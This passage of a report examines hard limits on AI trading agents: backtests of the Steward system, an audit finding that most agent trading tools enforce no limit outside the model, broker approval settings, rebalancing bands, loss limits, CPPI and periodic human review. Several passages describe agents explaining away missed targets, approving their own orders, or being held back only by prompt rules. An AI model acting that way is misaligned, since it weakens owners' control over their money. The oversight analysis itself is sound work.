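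Accepting the two misses therefore seems sensible, because they were small, the portfolio held less in shares than the benchmark, and the committee could still refuse it. But the misses could recur and grow, since nothing in the design limits how large a miss the agents may explain. A 25.6% drawdown this quarter could be followed by 28% next quarter, with an equally fluent memo. An owner could cap these misses with a hard limit looser than the soft target, such as code that rejects any allocation with a simulated drawdown above 30%. The paper's suggestion that the committee record a response to each flagged miss would also help, but only if its members read the memos.

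It is less clear how strictly the hard limits are enforced. A risk-officer agent enforces them, and the chief-investment-officer agent has instructions to comply. Code does all the calculations, but the paper describes no separate program that would block a non-compliant portfolio if both agents made a mistake. The example didn't test this, because its tracking error was only 2.41%. The agent that rewrites other agents' instructions can't edit the policy statement or the compliance files, which is a real protection. Steward likewise prevents the agents that revise its prompts from changing its blocking rules.

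All three authors co-founded Altbridge, and two of them run it, so they have a commercial interest in this kind of system. They acknowledge that their evidence is weak and present the run as an illustration that doesn't show whether the design would outperform.

### What Steward's limits saved and cost

The evidence on what hard limits do to a portfolio is better. Feng and colleagues tested Steward's rules on share prices from 2015 to 2026 without a language model. Each week, a simple program picked ten stocks at random from a list of 80. The researchers ran each of 50 random sequences twice, once with Steward's rules and once without. The rules reduced the maximum drawdown in all 50 cases, and its median fell from 37% to 28%.

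The median return also fell, from 17% to 14% a year. Over ten years, $100,000 would grow to about $481,000 at 17% and $371,000 at 14%. Both returns are overstated because the stocks were chosen in 2026, which favours companies that had done well by then, but the comparison between them is more reliable.

Simply keeping about a quarter of the unprotected portfolio in cash would have done nearly as well. It would also have reduced a 37% drawdown to about 28%, and would have returned roughly 13% a year before interest. So with random picks, the rules worked mostly by reducing risk, and the return per unit of volatility barely changed.

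The rules helped more when the program bought the stocks that had recently risen most. The maximum drawdown fell from 61% to 33%, though the annual return also fell, from 61% to 41%. Most of the reduction in drawdown came from a rule that sells everything after a 3% daily loss. Without that rule, the maximum drawdown was 60%. The caps and stop-loss orders did soften some individual crashes, including 2020, when the drawdown was 25% instead of 36%. Feng and colleagues don't report results without the selling rule for random picks, so the drop from 37% to 28% can't be attributed to the caps alone.

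The full system, including its language models, then ran from 8 April to 10 September 2026 in a paper account, which uses live prices but no real money. It gained 5.0%, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 12.4%. Steward's volatility was lower than the fund's, at 9.0% against 12.4%, but its maximum drawdown was larger, at 6.0% against 4.5%.

A simulation that carried out the agents' intended trades, including the risk manager's changes, gained 12.2%, which was 7.2 percentage points more than the real account. The real account was only 56% invested on average, compared with 79% in the simulation. One reason is that 180 of its 492 orders expired or were cancelled without filling. The simulation assumes that every order fills, which no real account can achieve. The hard rules also trimmed purchases, and stop-loss orders triggered during the day sold some holdings that the simulation would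 have kept. Feng and colleagues don't separate these effects, so the gap can't be attributed to the limits alone.

Caution does not explain the whole shortfall against the market, because a portfolio with 56% in the S&P 500 fund and the rest in short-term government debt would have gained 7.5%, with a drawdown of 2.5%.

Steward lost only 0.3% between 22 June and 29 July, while a fund of chip-making stocks fell 24.6%. The agents had sold their chip stocks in May. The hard limits contributed little to this result, since a program that bought stocks that had recently performed well lost 27% over the same period under the same rules.

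### How many systems have hard limits

Most published trading agents have nothing like Steward's blocking rules. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs and, where it was public, their code. None of the seven with public code enforced a stop-loss, a cap on positions or a drawdown limit outside the language model. The most popular, TradingAgents, has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, but its stop-loss is only a field that the model fills in on a report. FinAgent has a stop-loss in a strategy that its program never runs. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss that are both missing from its code.

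None of the seven releases can send an order to a broker. They are research prototypes that print decisions or replay old prices, so they have less need of a cap. The problem arises when someone connects one to a real account and assumes that it includes the risk controls described in the paper.

The October 2026 audit of options agents is more relevant to real money, since 22 of its 26 systems can place orders. Ten of these 22 enforce a limit outside the model before an order goes out. This share overstates how common such limits are, because six of the ten are among nine little-known projects that Wang and Saxena picked to illustrate particular designs. Among the brokers' own interfaces and the more popular open-source projects, only 4 of 15 have such a limit. The two systems with the most safeguards had zero and three stars on GitHub.

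The audit was right to count a rule in a prompt as only a partial safeguard. One project, tasty-agent, uses its prompt to tell the model to seek confirmation, but its order tool will place a live trade with a single call. However, the audit's scores come from public code and documents, so a broker would get no credit for an undocumented safeguard.

Options also show how a hard limit can measure the wrong thing. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price until a set date. The seller collects a fee and must buy the shares if the buyer asks. Suppose an agent sells a put at $100 a share, buys another at $95 as protection, and keeps $100 in fees. It can lose at most $400. Without the second put, it can lose $9,900 for the same fee. An agent that sells a call must deliver shares at a fixed price if the buyer asks, so its potential loss is unlimited if it doesn't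 own the shares.

A cap on spending wouldn't stop either trade, because selling an option brings money in. A cap on the number of contracts would treat the $400 risk and the $9,900 risk the same. Of the 13 systems that could reach an unlimited loss, four had a cap on order size. The limit has to apply to the worst possible loss, which code can calculate before the order goes out. Only four of the 22 systems had such a limit.

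### Limits in retail accounts

For most retail customers, the main hard limit is the amount they put in the agent's account. If a customer gives the agent $5,000 and it can't borrow or sell unprotected options, the customer can lose all $5,000, as Robinhood warns, but no more. This limit works well for an experiment with spare money, but it gives much less protection to someone who wants an agent to rebalance an entire $100,000 portfolio, because the whole portfolio must go into the account.

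According to Finder, Webull connects agents directly to the customer's main account, and its disclosures describe no separate one. Coinbase lets customers choose between an isolated portfolio and their main account. In June it promised that customers would "soon" be able to set a maximum trade size. Finder's later review lists caps on trade size, limits on capital and restrictions on which assets the agent may trade. These controls are much closer to the hard limits in an investment policy statement.

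The audit's findings on the interfaces of the eight brokers and exchanges appear below. "Share cost" means the account may have to buy shares at the agreed price, however far their market price has fallen. An unlimited loss is possible only if the account also has permission to sell unprotected options.

| Interface | Approval of each order | Worst loss on options |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | The customer can waive it | Share cost |
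| Alpaca | None | Share cost |
| Public | None | Unlimited |
| Webull | None | Unlimited |
| OKX | None | Unlimited |
| tastytrade | The agent can confirm its own test order | Unlimited |
| Interactive Brokers | Required in October | Unlimited |
| TradeStation | Required | Unlimited |

Alpaca's agents need no approval, but the broker refuses unprotected options for every customer, so that limit applies whatever the agent's own code does. Webull's software has controls on order size, but the part that checks options orders never applies them.

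Approval protects customers less than it appears to, because a customer who sees an order to sell a put for a $100 fee may not notice that the protective purchase is missing. It is also becoming less common, since Interactive Brokers had dropped the requirement for eligible clients by December. At Robinhood, approvals were still "rolling out for outside agents" when Finder wrote its guide.

### Heavy losses inside every limit

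Even well-designed limits allow large losses. Steward's caps allow a portfolio to be 90% invested. In 2020 the S&P 500 fund fell 34%. A $100,000 portfolio with 90% in shares that fell as far would have lost about $31,000, even if every holding and sector was within its cap. Caps on holdings and sectors protect against one company or industry doing badly, but do little when most shares fall together.

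A daily limit also allows losses to build up over several days. A portfolio that lost 2.9% a day would never reach Steward's 3% threshold, but it would be down 25.5% after ten days.

The hard limits in Ang and colleagues' policy statement allow even larger losses, because only the soft limit mentions them. A portfolio identical to the 60/40 benchmark passes because its tracking error is zero, even though that benchmark had a drawdown of 34.3% in their simulation.

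An owner can still use hard limits to cap the total loss, but only by limiting how much the agent can put at risk. If the owner can't bear to lose more than $10,000 and thinks shares could halve, the agent should hold no more than $20,000 of them. Most investors want more in shares than that. To hold more and still cap the loss at $10,000, they would need a way to sell as prices fall, which would work only if there were buyers at those prices.

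## Choosing rebalancing bands, position caps and loss limits

The owner has to choose a number for every limit. If a limit is too tight, the agent trades too often or stops when nothing is wrong, and if it is too loose, the portfolio can stray too far or lose more than the owner can bear. A good way to judge a number is to work out how far the market has to move before the limit takes effect.

The table does this for the $100,000 portfolio with 60% in shares, assuming that bond prices stay flat and that the agent doesn't trade while share prices fall.

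| Limit | Fall in shares that reaches it | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Band of 2 points either side of 60% | 7.9% | Buy shares |
| Band of 5 points | 18.5% | Buy shares |
| Band of 10 points | 33.3% | Buy shares |
| 3% loss in a day | 5% in one day | Stop buying |
| 15% drawdown | 25% | Halt |
| 25% drawdown | 41.7% | Halt or sell |

At the lower edge of the 5-point band, the $40,000 of bonds makes up 45% of the portfolio. The portfolio is then worth $88,889 and the shares $48,889, which is 18.5% less than their initial $60,000. For the loss limits, each 1% fall in shares lowers the portfolio's value by 0.6%, so shares must fall 5% to cause a 3% loss and 41.7% to cause a 25% drawdown.

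With rebalancing, the portfolio reaches its drawdown limit after a slightly smaller fall in share prices. If the agent buys back to 60% each time shares leave the 5-point band, a 39.2% fall in share prices produces a 25% drawdown, because the portfolio owns more shares on the way down.

### Calendars, bands and the no-trade region

An agent can rebalance on fixed dates or whenever an asset leaves its band. *Rebalancing or not rebalancing?* (2019), a guide from Hong Kong's investor-education council (IFEC), describes some robo-advisers that rebalance yearly and others that rebalance when an asset drifts beyond a set margin, such as 10%. Some large investors combine the two methods. *The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing* (Harvey, Mazzoleni and Melone, 2025) gives the example of the pension fund for Sacramento County's employees, which rebalances every quarter, or sooner if an asset leaves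 its band.

Fixed rebalancing dates are easy to check, but a portfolio can drift a long way between them. *The rebalancing edge* (Zhang, Ahluwalia and colleagues, 2024) traced a 60/40 portfolio through the crash of early 2020. On 23 March it would have been 7 percentage points off target with monthly rebalancing and 10 points off with quarterly rebalancing. A 2-point band, checked daily, would have kept it within about 2 points of target.

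If trading were free, the best band would have zero width. With trading costs, very small deviations are not worth correcting. The harm from a deviation grows with its square, so being one point off target is a quarter as bad as being two points off, but trading away one point costs the same in both cases. The range around the target where a trade costs more than it gains is called the no-trade region.

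Gerhold, Guasoni and colleagues (2011), in *Transaction Costs, Trading Volume, and the Liquidity Premium*, derived its approximate width for a portfolio with one risky and one safe asset:

half-width = ∛(3 × w² × (1 − w)² × c ÷ 4a)

Here w is the target share of the risky asset, c is the gap between its buying and selling prices as a fraction of the price, and a measures the investor's risk aversion. With a target of 60% and a risk aversion of 5, the best band is about 2.1 percentage points either side of the target when the gap is 0.1%, and 4.4 points when it is 1%. A gap ten times as wide only about doubles the band, because the band grows with the cube root of the gap.

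The same model gives the price of choosing the wrong band. Straying from the target costs a × σ² × h² ÷ 6 a year, where h is the half-width and σ is the volatility of shares. Trading costs c × σ² × w² × (1 − w)² ÷ 4h. The formula above gives the width at which the two add up to the least. For the $100,000 portfolio, with a price gap of 0.1% and share volatility of 16%, the yearly costs are:

| Band either side of 60% | Straying | Trading | Total |
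|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | $0.21 | $3.69 | $3.90 |
| 2.1 points | $0.94 | $1.76 | $2.70 |
| 5 points | $5.33 | $0.74 | $6.07 |
| 10 points | $21.33 | $0.37 | $21.70 |

"Straying" is the certain return the investor would give up to avoid the extra risk, so it won't appear on any statement. The amounts are tiny, and an owner who picks 5 points instead of 2.1 loses about $3.40 a year. The model assumes steady volatility and no sudden crashes, and a fixed fee or a tax bill on each sale would favour a wider band, but an owner still doesn't need to agonise over the exact width.

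In this model, it is also best to trade only as far as the nearest edge of the band. After the 30% fall, the agent would buy $3,100 of shares to reach 55%, instead of $7,200 to reach 60%. A fixed fee per trade would be a reason to trade further into the band, since frequent small trades would then be expensive.

The cube-root rule also holds for a wider class of investor preferences, according to *Portfolio Optimization under Transaction Costs with Recursive Preferences* (2024), but it is much harder to extend to many assets. *Optimal Rebalancing Frequencies for Multidimensional Portfolios* (2015) describes computing the exact no-trade region for many assets as infeasible and works out how often to trade instead. An owner with six funds will have to use an approximate band for each.

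### Tests of bands and schedules

Zhang and colleagues work for Vanguard, whose retirement funds use a 2-point band. When an asset leaves the band, the funds trade back to 1.75 points from the target, so they stay close to the edge as the theory recommends. Vanguard (2025) reports that they previously traded back to 1 point. In 10,000 simulations of ten years each, the new rule compared with fixed dates as follows:

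| Rule | Trades in ten years | Average trade, share of portfolio | Largest drift in a year | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-point band | 92 | 0.88% | 1.98 points | 7.19% |
| Monthly | 120 | 2.00% | 2.41 points | 7.01% |
| Quarterly | 40 | 3.68% | 3.33 points | 7.08% |

The band had the smallest drift and the highest return, but the advantage in return is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues attribute it mainly to lower trading costs. Yet they multiply the cost of each trade by the number of trades in ten years, which makes the saving over monthly rebalancing about 0.17% for the whole decade. The gap in return is 0.18 percentage points every year, about ten times as much. Either their breakdown understates the saving, or lower trading costs explain only about a tenth of the gap.

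The cost estimates also assume that all of Vanguard's target-date funds trade at once, which doesn't apply to the owner of a $100,000 portfolio. Returns rose as the band widened from half a point, then levelled off between 1.75 and 2 points, so the results favour a 2-point band over a half-point one. The simulations tested no wider bands, so they don't show how a 5-point band would perform. *Best practices for portfolio rebalancing*, an earlier Vanguard paper by Zilbering, Jaconetti and Kinniry (2015), found no optimal rebalancing frequency or threshold.

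Harvey and colleagues used real prices from 1997 to 2023 to calculate how much better off a moderately cautious investor would have been, after allowing for risk, than one who never rebalanced. The gain was about 0.18% a year with a 2.5-point band and about 0.10% with month-end rebalancing. Without any rebalancing, a 60/40 portfolio would have drifted to roughly 80/20 over a decade. Whether to rebalance at all therefore matters much more than which sensible band to use.

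A 60/40 portfolio drifts outside a 1.1-point band and triggers a trade about once a month. With a 2.5-point band, this happens about once a quarter. The time between trades grows roughly with the square of the band's width, so an agent with a 5-point band would probably trade about once a year.

Very frequent trading is the clearer mistake. *Functionally Generated Portfolios Under Stochastic Transaction Costs* (2025) simulated a share portfolio over 1,000 days, including a temporary jump in trading costs. The portfolio finished 2.3% behind the market when rebalanced daily, but 0.93%, 1.84% and 1.73% ahead when rebalanced every 5, 10 and 20 days, respectively. Even monthly rebalancing can do worse than not trading. In *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2026), a portfolio of 476 assets rebalanced monthly to nearly equal weights trailed one that started with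 equal weights and never traded, over 2021–2025. The paper attributes the gap to trading costs, though a few stocks that kept rising would have the same effect.

Adding a rebalancing band or a loss limit to a schedule can change an agent's trading more than the owner expects. *Interpretable Allocation and Model-Predictive Rebalancing of Equity Portfolios* (2026) added both to a scheduled system, and the two brought forward between 20% and 61% of the system's new plans, depending on how it chose and weighted its stocks.

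### The cost of trading when everyone else does

The timing of a trade can matter more than the width of the band. Harvey and colleagues calculated each day how far a 60/40 portfolio would have drifted and found that the drift predicted the next day's prices. When shares were overweight by one standard deviation more than usual, they fell by about 0.16% to 0.17% the next day and bonds rose slightly. Most of the move reversed within two weeks, which suggests that large funds had pushed prices down by selling together. The pattern is absent from 1961 to 1997, when fewer funds rebalanced this way.

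The cost of rebalancing comes from selling after others have pushed the price down, or buying after they have pushed it up. For month-end rebalancing, a drift of one point is associated with a 0.39% worse price. A fund that trades 1% of its portfolio at that price every month loses about 0.05% a year. Funds that rebalance using bands lose about 0.11%, on cautious assumptions. Harvey and colleagues apply the midpoint, 0.08%, to $20 trillion of American retirement savings and estimate a loss of $16 billion a year.

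This reverses the ranking in Vanguard's simulations, where the band was cheaper. But Vanguard modelled the cost of its own trades, while Harvey and colleagues measured price movements across the market.

For the $100,000 portfolio, 0.08% is $80 a year, far more than the $3.40 that depends on the choice of band. Rebalancing once a month on a random day cut the cost to 0.006%, or $6. The portfolio's returns then differ slightly from those of one that rebalances on the usual date, with a tracking error of about 0.35%, which may matter to a pension fund but should not matter to a household.

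Large funds know about the problem. At a meeting with 16 pension funds, one told Harvey and colleagues that having its own traders exploit the pattern was easier than persuading its investment committee to change the policy. A simulated strategy that traded ahead of the funds earned about 10% a year before costs, with less than half the volatility of shares.

Parker (2026), in *Discussion of "The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing"*, finds the price effect credible but the cost small. He warns against reading too much into the effect's statistical strength, because Harvey and colleagues chose the 2.5-point cut-off and the last week of the month partly by checking which choices predicted returns best. He thinks the larger mistake is having a fixed 60% target, because the right allocation to shares should depend on volatility and on how expensive shares are.

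That is an argument for giving an agent more discretion, but it doesn't show that the agent would use it well. An agent that can change its own target can also justify any drift, so the owner would still need to set outer limits on each asset's share of the portfolio.

### Caps on holdings and orders

To set a cap on one holding, the owner needs to estimate how far it could fall and decide how much of the portfolio to risk on it. If a company's shares could halve and the owner can accept a 5% loss to the portfolio, the cap is 10%. If the estimate is wrong and the shares fall 80%, a holding at the cap loses the portfolio 8%, which is more than the owner agreed to risk.

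A cap that is too low can make the target impossible to reach. With six permitted funds and a cap of 15% on each, the agent can invest at most 90% of the money. A 10% cap makes sense for a single company but not for a fund that holds hundreds of them, so the owner should set separate caps for companies and funds.

A low cap can also force the agent to sell holdings that have risen in price. If a $10,000 holding in a $100,000 portfolio doubles while everything else stays flat, it becomes 18.2% of a $110,000 portfolio, and a 10% cap on existing holdings requires a sale of $9,000. The owner then misses a $9,000 gain if the shares double again, but avoids a $4,500 loss if they halve. A cap that applies only to new purchases avoids the forced sale but lets the risk grow.

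The cap on single orders should be slightly above the largest order that the owner would want. For the 60/40 portfolio, the purchase needed to return to target is $24,000 multiplied by the percentage fall in shares, or $7,200 after a 30% fall. A $10,000 cap allows this purchase in one order until shares have fallen 41.7%, and a $5,000 cap allows it until they have fallen 20.8%. Setting the cap too low does fairly little harm if the other limits let the agent split the purchase over several orders. A $50,000 cap would never obstruct rebalancing, but it would let one bad order move half the portfolio.

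### Daily loss and drawdown limits

A daily loss limit should be well beyond an ordinary bad day. If shares have a volatility of 16% a year, their typical daily move is about 1%. The 60/40 portfolio would reach a 1% loss limit when shares fell 1.7%. If returns followed a bell curve, that would happen about 12 days a year, so the agent would stop roughly once a month with nothing wrong. Reaching a 3% limit would require a fall in shares five times the typical move. Real markets have more such days than a bell curve predicts, but these days are still rare enough to deserve the owner's attention.

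The same loss limit is stricter for a riskier portfolio. With 90% in shares, a 3.3% fall in share prices reaches the 3% limit. An owner who raises the share target without changing the loss limit will see more halts.

A sensible drawdown limit depends on how much the target allocation would lose by itself. Ang and colleagues simulated a 34.3% drawdown for a 60/40 portfolio. If that happened again, a 25% limit would stop an agent that had followed its instructions perfectly. An owner who can't bear a loss of that size should hold fewer shares from the start.

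Both kinds of loss limit also count losses from the agent's mistakes together with losses from market movements. Comparing the agent's returns with those of a plain 60/40 portfolio separates the two. If both lose 3% on a day when shares fall 5%, the agent has probably done nothing wrong, but if the agent loses 3% while the plain portfolio is flat, the owner should investigate. Large investors limit this gap by capping tracking error. According to Harvey and colleagues, the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund reports a limit of 1.25%, much tighter than the 6% in Ang and colleagues' policy statement.

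A limit on the gap does not restrict losses in a crash, so the owner needs one limit to detect a faulty agent and another to cap losses from any cause.

### Putting a floor under the portfolio

Constant-proportion portfolio insurance, or CPPI, is a rule for selling shares as prices fall so that the portfolio stays above a chosen floor. Perold and Sharpe (1988), in *Dynamic Strategies for Asset Allocation*, give the formula:

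money in shares = multiplier × (portfolio value − floor)

Suppose the owner sets a floor of $80,000 and a multiplier of 3. The $100,000 portfolio is $20,000 above its floor, so the rule puts $60,000 in shares, the same as the 60/40 target. If shares fall 30%, the portfolio is worth $82,000, only $2,000 above the floor. The rule now allows $6,000 in shares, so the agent sells $36,000 of the remaining $42,000. An agent rebalancing to 60/40 would instead buy $7,200 of shares.

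The two agents began with identical portfolios. The table compares them with an owner who does nothing, assuming nobody trades again after the first fall.

| Rule after the 30% fall | Value if shares fully recover | Value if shares fall another 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | $100,000 | $73,600 |
| Rebalance, buying $7,200 | $103,100 | $72,160 |
| CPPI, selling $36,000 | $84,600 | $80,800 |

The choice between rebalancing and constant proportion portfolio insurance (CPPI) depends on which kind of market the owner wants to be prepared for. Rebalancing does better than CPPI when prices reverse, but worse when they keep falling. Harvey writes in an article for CFA Institute that rebalancing by rule can deepen drawdowns. CPPI also does well in a long rise, because it buys more shares as the portfolio's value moves further above its floor.

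The choice also depends on what other investors do. Perold and Sharpe argue that investors who follow the more popular rule subsidise those who follow the less popular one. If many investors sell as prices fall, there are too few buyers and the market becomes more volatile, which rewards those who rebalance. This is why portfolio insurance has had a poor reputation since the crash of 1987.

The floor holds only if the agent can sell in time. With a multiplier of 3, a one-third fall in shares before the agent trades wipes out the $20,000 above the floor. If shares opened 40% lower, the $60,000 would become $36,000 and the portfolio would be worth $76,000, $4,000 below its floor. In general, the floor fails if shares fall by more than one divided by the multiplier before the agent trades, so a multiplier of 5 can withstand only a 20% fall. Black and Perold (1993) later set out the full theory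 of the strategy in *Theory of constant proportion portfolio insurance*.

A model in which prices never jump leaves out this danger. Cont and Tankov (2007), in *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance in presence of Jumps in Asset Prices*, point out that an investor in such a model could raise expected returns without limit and with no risk to the floor by raising the multiplier. They added sudden falls to the model and fitted it to ten years of daily prices for Microsoft and General Motors. The chance of the portfolio falling below its floor within five years reached 5% at a multiplier of about 5.5 for Microsoft and 6 for General Motors.

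These estimates assume that the historical data include enough crashes. The price data end in December 2006, so they exclude General Motors' bankruptcy in 2009. A broad fund is less likely than a single company to lose a third of its value overnight, but an owner should still choose a lower multiplier than the historical data appear to allow.

The relevant fall is the one between two trades, whether they are a night or a month apart. A 2017 Society of Actuaries article found that CPPI did better in falling markets with daily trades than with weekly or monthly ones. *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance*, a Copenhagen Business School paper, points out that the extra trades raise trading costs. Anything that stops the agent from selling, including a halt, lengthens the time between trades and makes the floor less reliable.

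Some owners raise the floor after gains to protect their profits. A 20% drawdown limit does this by setting the floor at 80% of the latest peak. Suppose shares rise 10% and the portfolio reaches $106,000. With the floor still at $80,000, CPPI allows $78,000 in shares and the agent buys $12,000. With the floor raised to $84,800, it allows $63,600 and the agent sells $2,400. The rule now sells after both rises and falls. Perold and Sharpe warn that such resets can change a strategy completely. If the floor also moves down with the portfolio, so that it is always 80% of the current value, the rule becomes ordinary 60/40 rebalancing and no longer protects a minimum value.

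### Limits that depend on volatility

Many professional investors limit the estimated risk of a portfolio instead of its holdings. A common measure is value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small fraction of days, such as 5%. If returns follow a bell curve and only the shares carry risk, the 5% value at risk is the value of the shares times 1.65 times their typical daily move. For $60,000 of shares with 16% yearly volatility, or about 1% a day, that is about $1,000.

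Suppose the owner sets the limit at $1,000. If volatility drops to 8%, the agent can hold $120,000 of shares, which is more than the whole portfolio, so the limit no longer restricts the agent. If volatility rises to 32%, the agent can hold only $30,000. Volatility estimates usually come from recent prices, and volatility tends to jump when prices fall, so the limit is loosest just before a crash and tightens only after prices have started to fall. A limit on volatility itself has the same problem.

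*Market Regime-Based Multi-Asset Portfolio Optimization Using Nested Clustered Optimization* (2026) tested a strategy that, like a value-at-risk limit, relied on past data. It used the data to decide whether markets were calm or stressed, and moved between riskier and safer assets accordingly. Over 56 months it rebalanced 47 times, and its average monthly turnover was 24.6%, against 5.4% for a version that ignored market conditions. Trading costs were about 0.3% a year. Bad timing hurt performance more, because the strategy often sold just after a shock and bought back after much of the rebound.

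Cutting risk when volatility rises can be reasonable. In Gerhold and colleagues' model, the best fraction of a portfolio to hold in stocks is their expected return above cash, divided by risk aversion and by the square of volatility. If volatility doubles and the expected return stays the same, a best fraction of 60% drops to 15%. But stocks are cheaper after a crash, so their expected return may also be higher. Parker says an investor should trade against temporary price movements but not permanent ones. Nobody can reliably tell them apart at the time, and a value-at-risk limit forces sales in both cases.

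An owner can make the limit steadier by estimating volatility over several years instead of several weeks, but the limit will then adjust late to a real change in risk. For a household portfolio, a fixed cap on the share held in stocks is easier to understand and doesn't loosen in calm markets.

### When limits conflict

Limits that make sense separately can conflict. After the 30% fall, the $7,200 purchase is 8.8% of the $82,000 portfolio. If the owner has capped daily turnover at 5%, the agent can buy $4,100 on the first day and, if prices hold, the remaining $3,100 on the second. But the first purchase raises shares to 56.2% of the portfolio, back inside the 5-point band, and an agent that trades only when shares are outside the band will stop there. The owner has to specify whether the agent should still buy the remaining $3,100.

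How long the trade takes also depends on how turnover is defined. If the cap counts the bonds sold as well as the shares bought, the total is $14,400 and the trade takes four days. If it counts only the shares bought, buying just enough to reach the edge of the band uses $3,100, which fits within one day's limit.

A ban on buying after a 3% daily loss blocks the purchase on the first day. The halt at a 15% drawdown can block it for much longer, until the portfolio recovers to $85,000, which takes a 7.1% rise in shares. By then the agent needs to buy only $6,000, at higher prices. If shares go on to recover fully, the delay costs about $1,090. If they fall another 20% first, the halt saves $1,440. With a 15% halt and a 10-point band, the agent never rebalances during a steady fall, because the halt takes effect once shares have fallen 25%, before they reach the 33.3% fall that would trigger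 the band.

Conflicts with a selling rule are more dangerous. At a 5% daily cap, the $36,000 sale that CPPI requires would take nine days. After the first day the agent would still hold $37,900 of shares with only $2,000 above the floor, so a further 5.3% fall in share prices would breach the floor. The $1,000 value-at-risk limit conflicts directly with the rebalancing band. If volatility has doubled, the agent has to sell about $12,000 of shares to meet the value-at-risk limit and buy $7,200 to meet the band.

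The owner can settle these conflicts by ranking the limits according to their purpose. If the ban on buying is meant to stop a faulty agent, it can exempt purchases of broad funds that only bring the portfolio back to its band. If it is meant to limit losses in a crash, it should have no exemption, and the owner should expect to miss some recoveries. Sales that protect a floor need an exemption from the turnover cap, because the cap could otherwise block them.

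A short program can find most of these conflicts before the agent handles any money. It needs only the limits and a few invented price paths, such as a 30% fall overnight, a loss of 3% a day for two weeks, and a crash followed by a full recovery. If two limits require opposite trades on any of these paths, the owner can change one of the limits while markets are calm.

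## What periodic human review can and cannot catch

A short program can find conflicts between limits before an agent handles any money, but someone still has to examine what the agent does afterwards. In a periodic review, people check whether the agent stayed within its limits, judge whether its decisions were sound, and decide whether to change its limits, model or instructions. These tasks need different records, so it makes sense to schedule them separately.

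| When | Task | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Daily, by code | Check that the agent kept its limits | The broker's record of orders and holdings |
| Monthly | Compare holdings with the target allocation and read the explanations for missed soft targets | Daily holdings, and a list of misses made by code |
| Quarterly | Judge a sample of decisions | What the agent read, the reasons it gave and the order it placed, all saved at the time |
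| Quarterly, on a different day | Approve or reject changes | The exact change, test results and the model version |
| Yearly | Check that the portfolio still suits the owner | The policy statement and the owner's age, income and plans |

Keeping changes to a different day makes it less likely that the owner will rewrite the agent's instructions in annoyance at a bad quarter.

Steward, the open-source system described earlier, placed 492 orders in 102 trading days, or about 300 a quarter. At two minutes each, a reviewer would need ten hours to read a quarter's orders, but only 40 minutes to read a random sample of 20. If 5% of the orders share a fault, the sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them. If only one order is faulty, the chance is under 7%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find recurring faults, but it will probably miss an isolated mistake, so the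 reviewer should also read the largest orders.

Professional firms have neglected much simpler checks. In 2021 the American securities regulator, the SEC, reported that nearly all the robo-advisers it had examined had received a deficiency letter. According to Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021), some firms had no procedures for checking whether their algorithms worked as intended or whether rebalancing happened as promised. Many didn't test whether the advice matched clients' objectives. Stradley's *SEC Spotlight on Robo-Advisers* (2021) quotes the examiners' concern that poorly supervised code might not handle unusual markets, such as a large move in oil prices.

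The examiners also described better practice at some firms, which tested their algorithms at least quarterly and involved staff other than the developers. Firms with adequate compliance programmes received no citations for portfolio management, but the programmes may not be the reason, since careful firms probably do most things better. Most of these systems followed fixed rules, which makes them much easier to check than a language model.

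### How long returns take to reveal a fault

The obvious way to judge an agent is to compare its returns with those of a plain 60/40 portfolio. Suppose the agent beats that portfolio by one percentage point a year on average, with a tracking error of 2%. Dividing the first number by the second gives its information ratio, 0.5. The strength of the evidence that the agent has skill is roughly:

t-statistic = information ratio × √years

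Researchers usually want a t-statistic of about 2, which an agent with no skill would reach by luck about one time in forty. A skilled agent with an information ratio of 0.5 would need about 16 years to reach it. After one quarter its t-statistic would be only about 0.25, so it would trail the plain portfolio in about 40% of quarters. An agent that lost one point a year to the plain portfolio would still beat it in about 40% of quarters.

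Sixteen years is also optimistic, because bad luck would still leave half of such agents below 2 by then. The owner would have to wait 34 years for 90% of them to pass even a slightly easier test, one that an unskilled agent has a 5% chance of passing. A better agent needs less time, but one good year is still weak evidence of skill. Firstlinks, an Australian investment publication, calculates that a manager with no skill has a 17% chance of showing an information ratio of 1 after a year.

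The formula assumes that one period's return doesn't help predict the next. *Macro Economists in the Machine* (2026), a study of language-model agents that build commodity portfolios, cites earlier work showing that scaling by the square root of time can mislead when this assumption fails.

Real portfolios are just as hard to tell apart. *Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios* (2026) compared the Sharpe ratios (return above cash divided by volatility) of six asset mixes and found that twenty years of data were not enough to establish some of the differences between them. *Why No One Can Tell Who's Winning*, an older study that simulated 100 managers over ten years, concluded that standard methods can't detect skill at the levels managers realistically achieve.

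If an agent's advantage fades too quickly, waiting longer won't provide enough evidence to confirm it. *Certified Alpha Capacity* (2026) calculates how slowly the advantage must fade for a test with a 5% false-positive risk to have a 90% chance of confirming it. At an initial Sharpe ratio of 1, the advantage must take at least 11.9 years to halve. At a ratio of 3, the minimum is 1.3 years, and the same formula gives 47 years for a ratio of 0.5.

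Owners who run several agents and keep the best performer, as some Robinhood customers were doing, may also mistake luck for skill. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) points out that the strategy with the highest measured Sharpe ratio may not be the best one. If ten agents have no skill and trade independently, the luckiest will, on average, show an information ratio of about 1.5 after a year.

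A test updated every month can find bad performance sooner. Yashchin and co-authors used CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method from factory quality control. In its usual form, the reviewer adds up each month's shortfall, resets the total to zero whenever it becomes favourable, and investigates if it crosses a set threshold. They report that CUSUM detects performance no better than the benchmark in 40 months, compared with the often-quoted 40 years, and detects underperformance faster still. Lowering the threshold triggers alarms sooner but also causes more false alarms, which is acceptable if an alarm leads only to a closer look. Even so, 40 months spans more than 13 quarterly reviews.

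A reviewer can see some faults immediately in an agent's holdings. Suppose an agent with a 60% target for shares keeps 75% of a $100,000 portfolio in shares for a quarter in which shares rise 4% and bonds stay flat. It earns $3,000 instead of $2,400, so a reviewer who looked only at returns would think it was doing well. The list of holdings shows the extra $15,000 in shares on the first day. Review is supposed to catch slow faults like this one.

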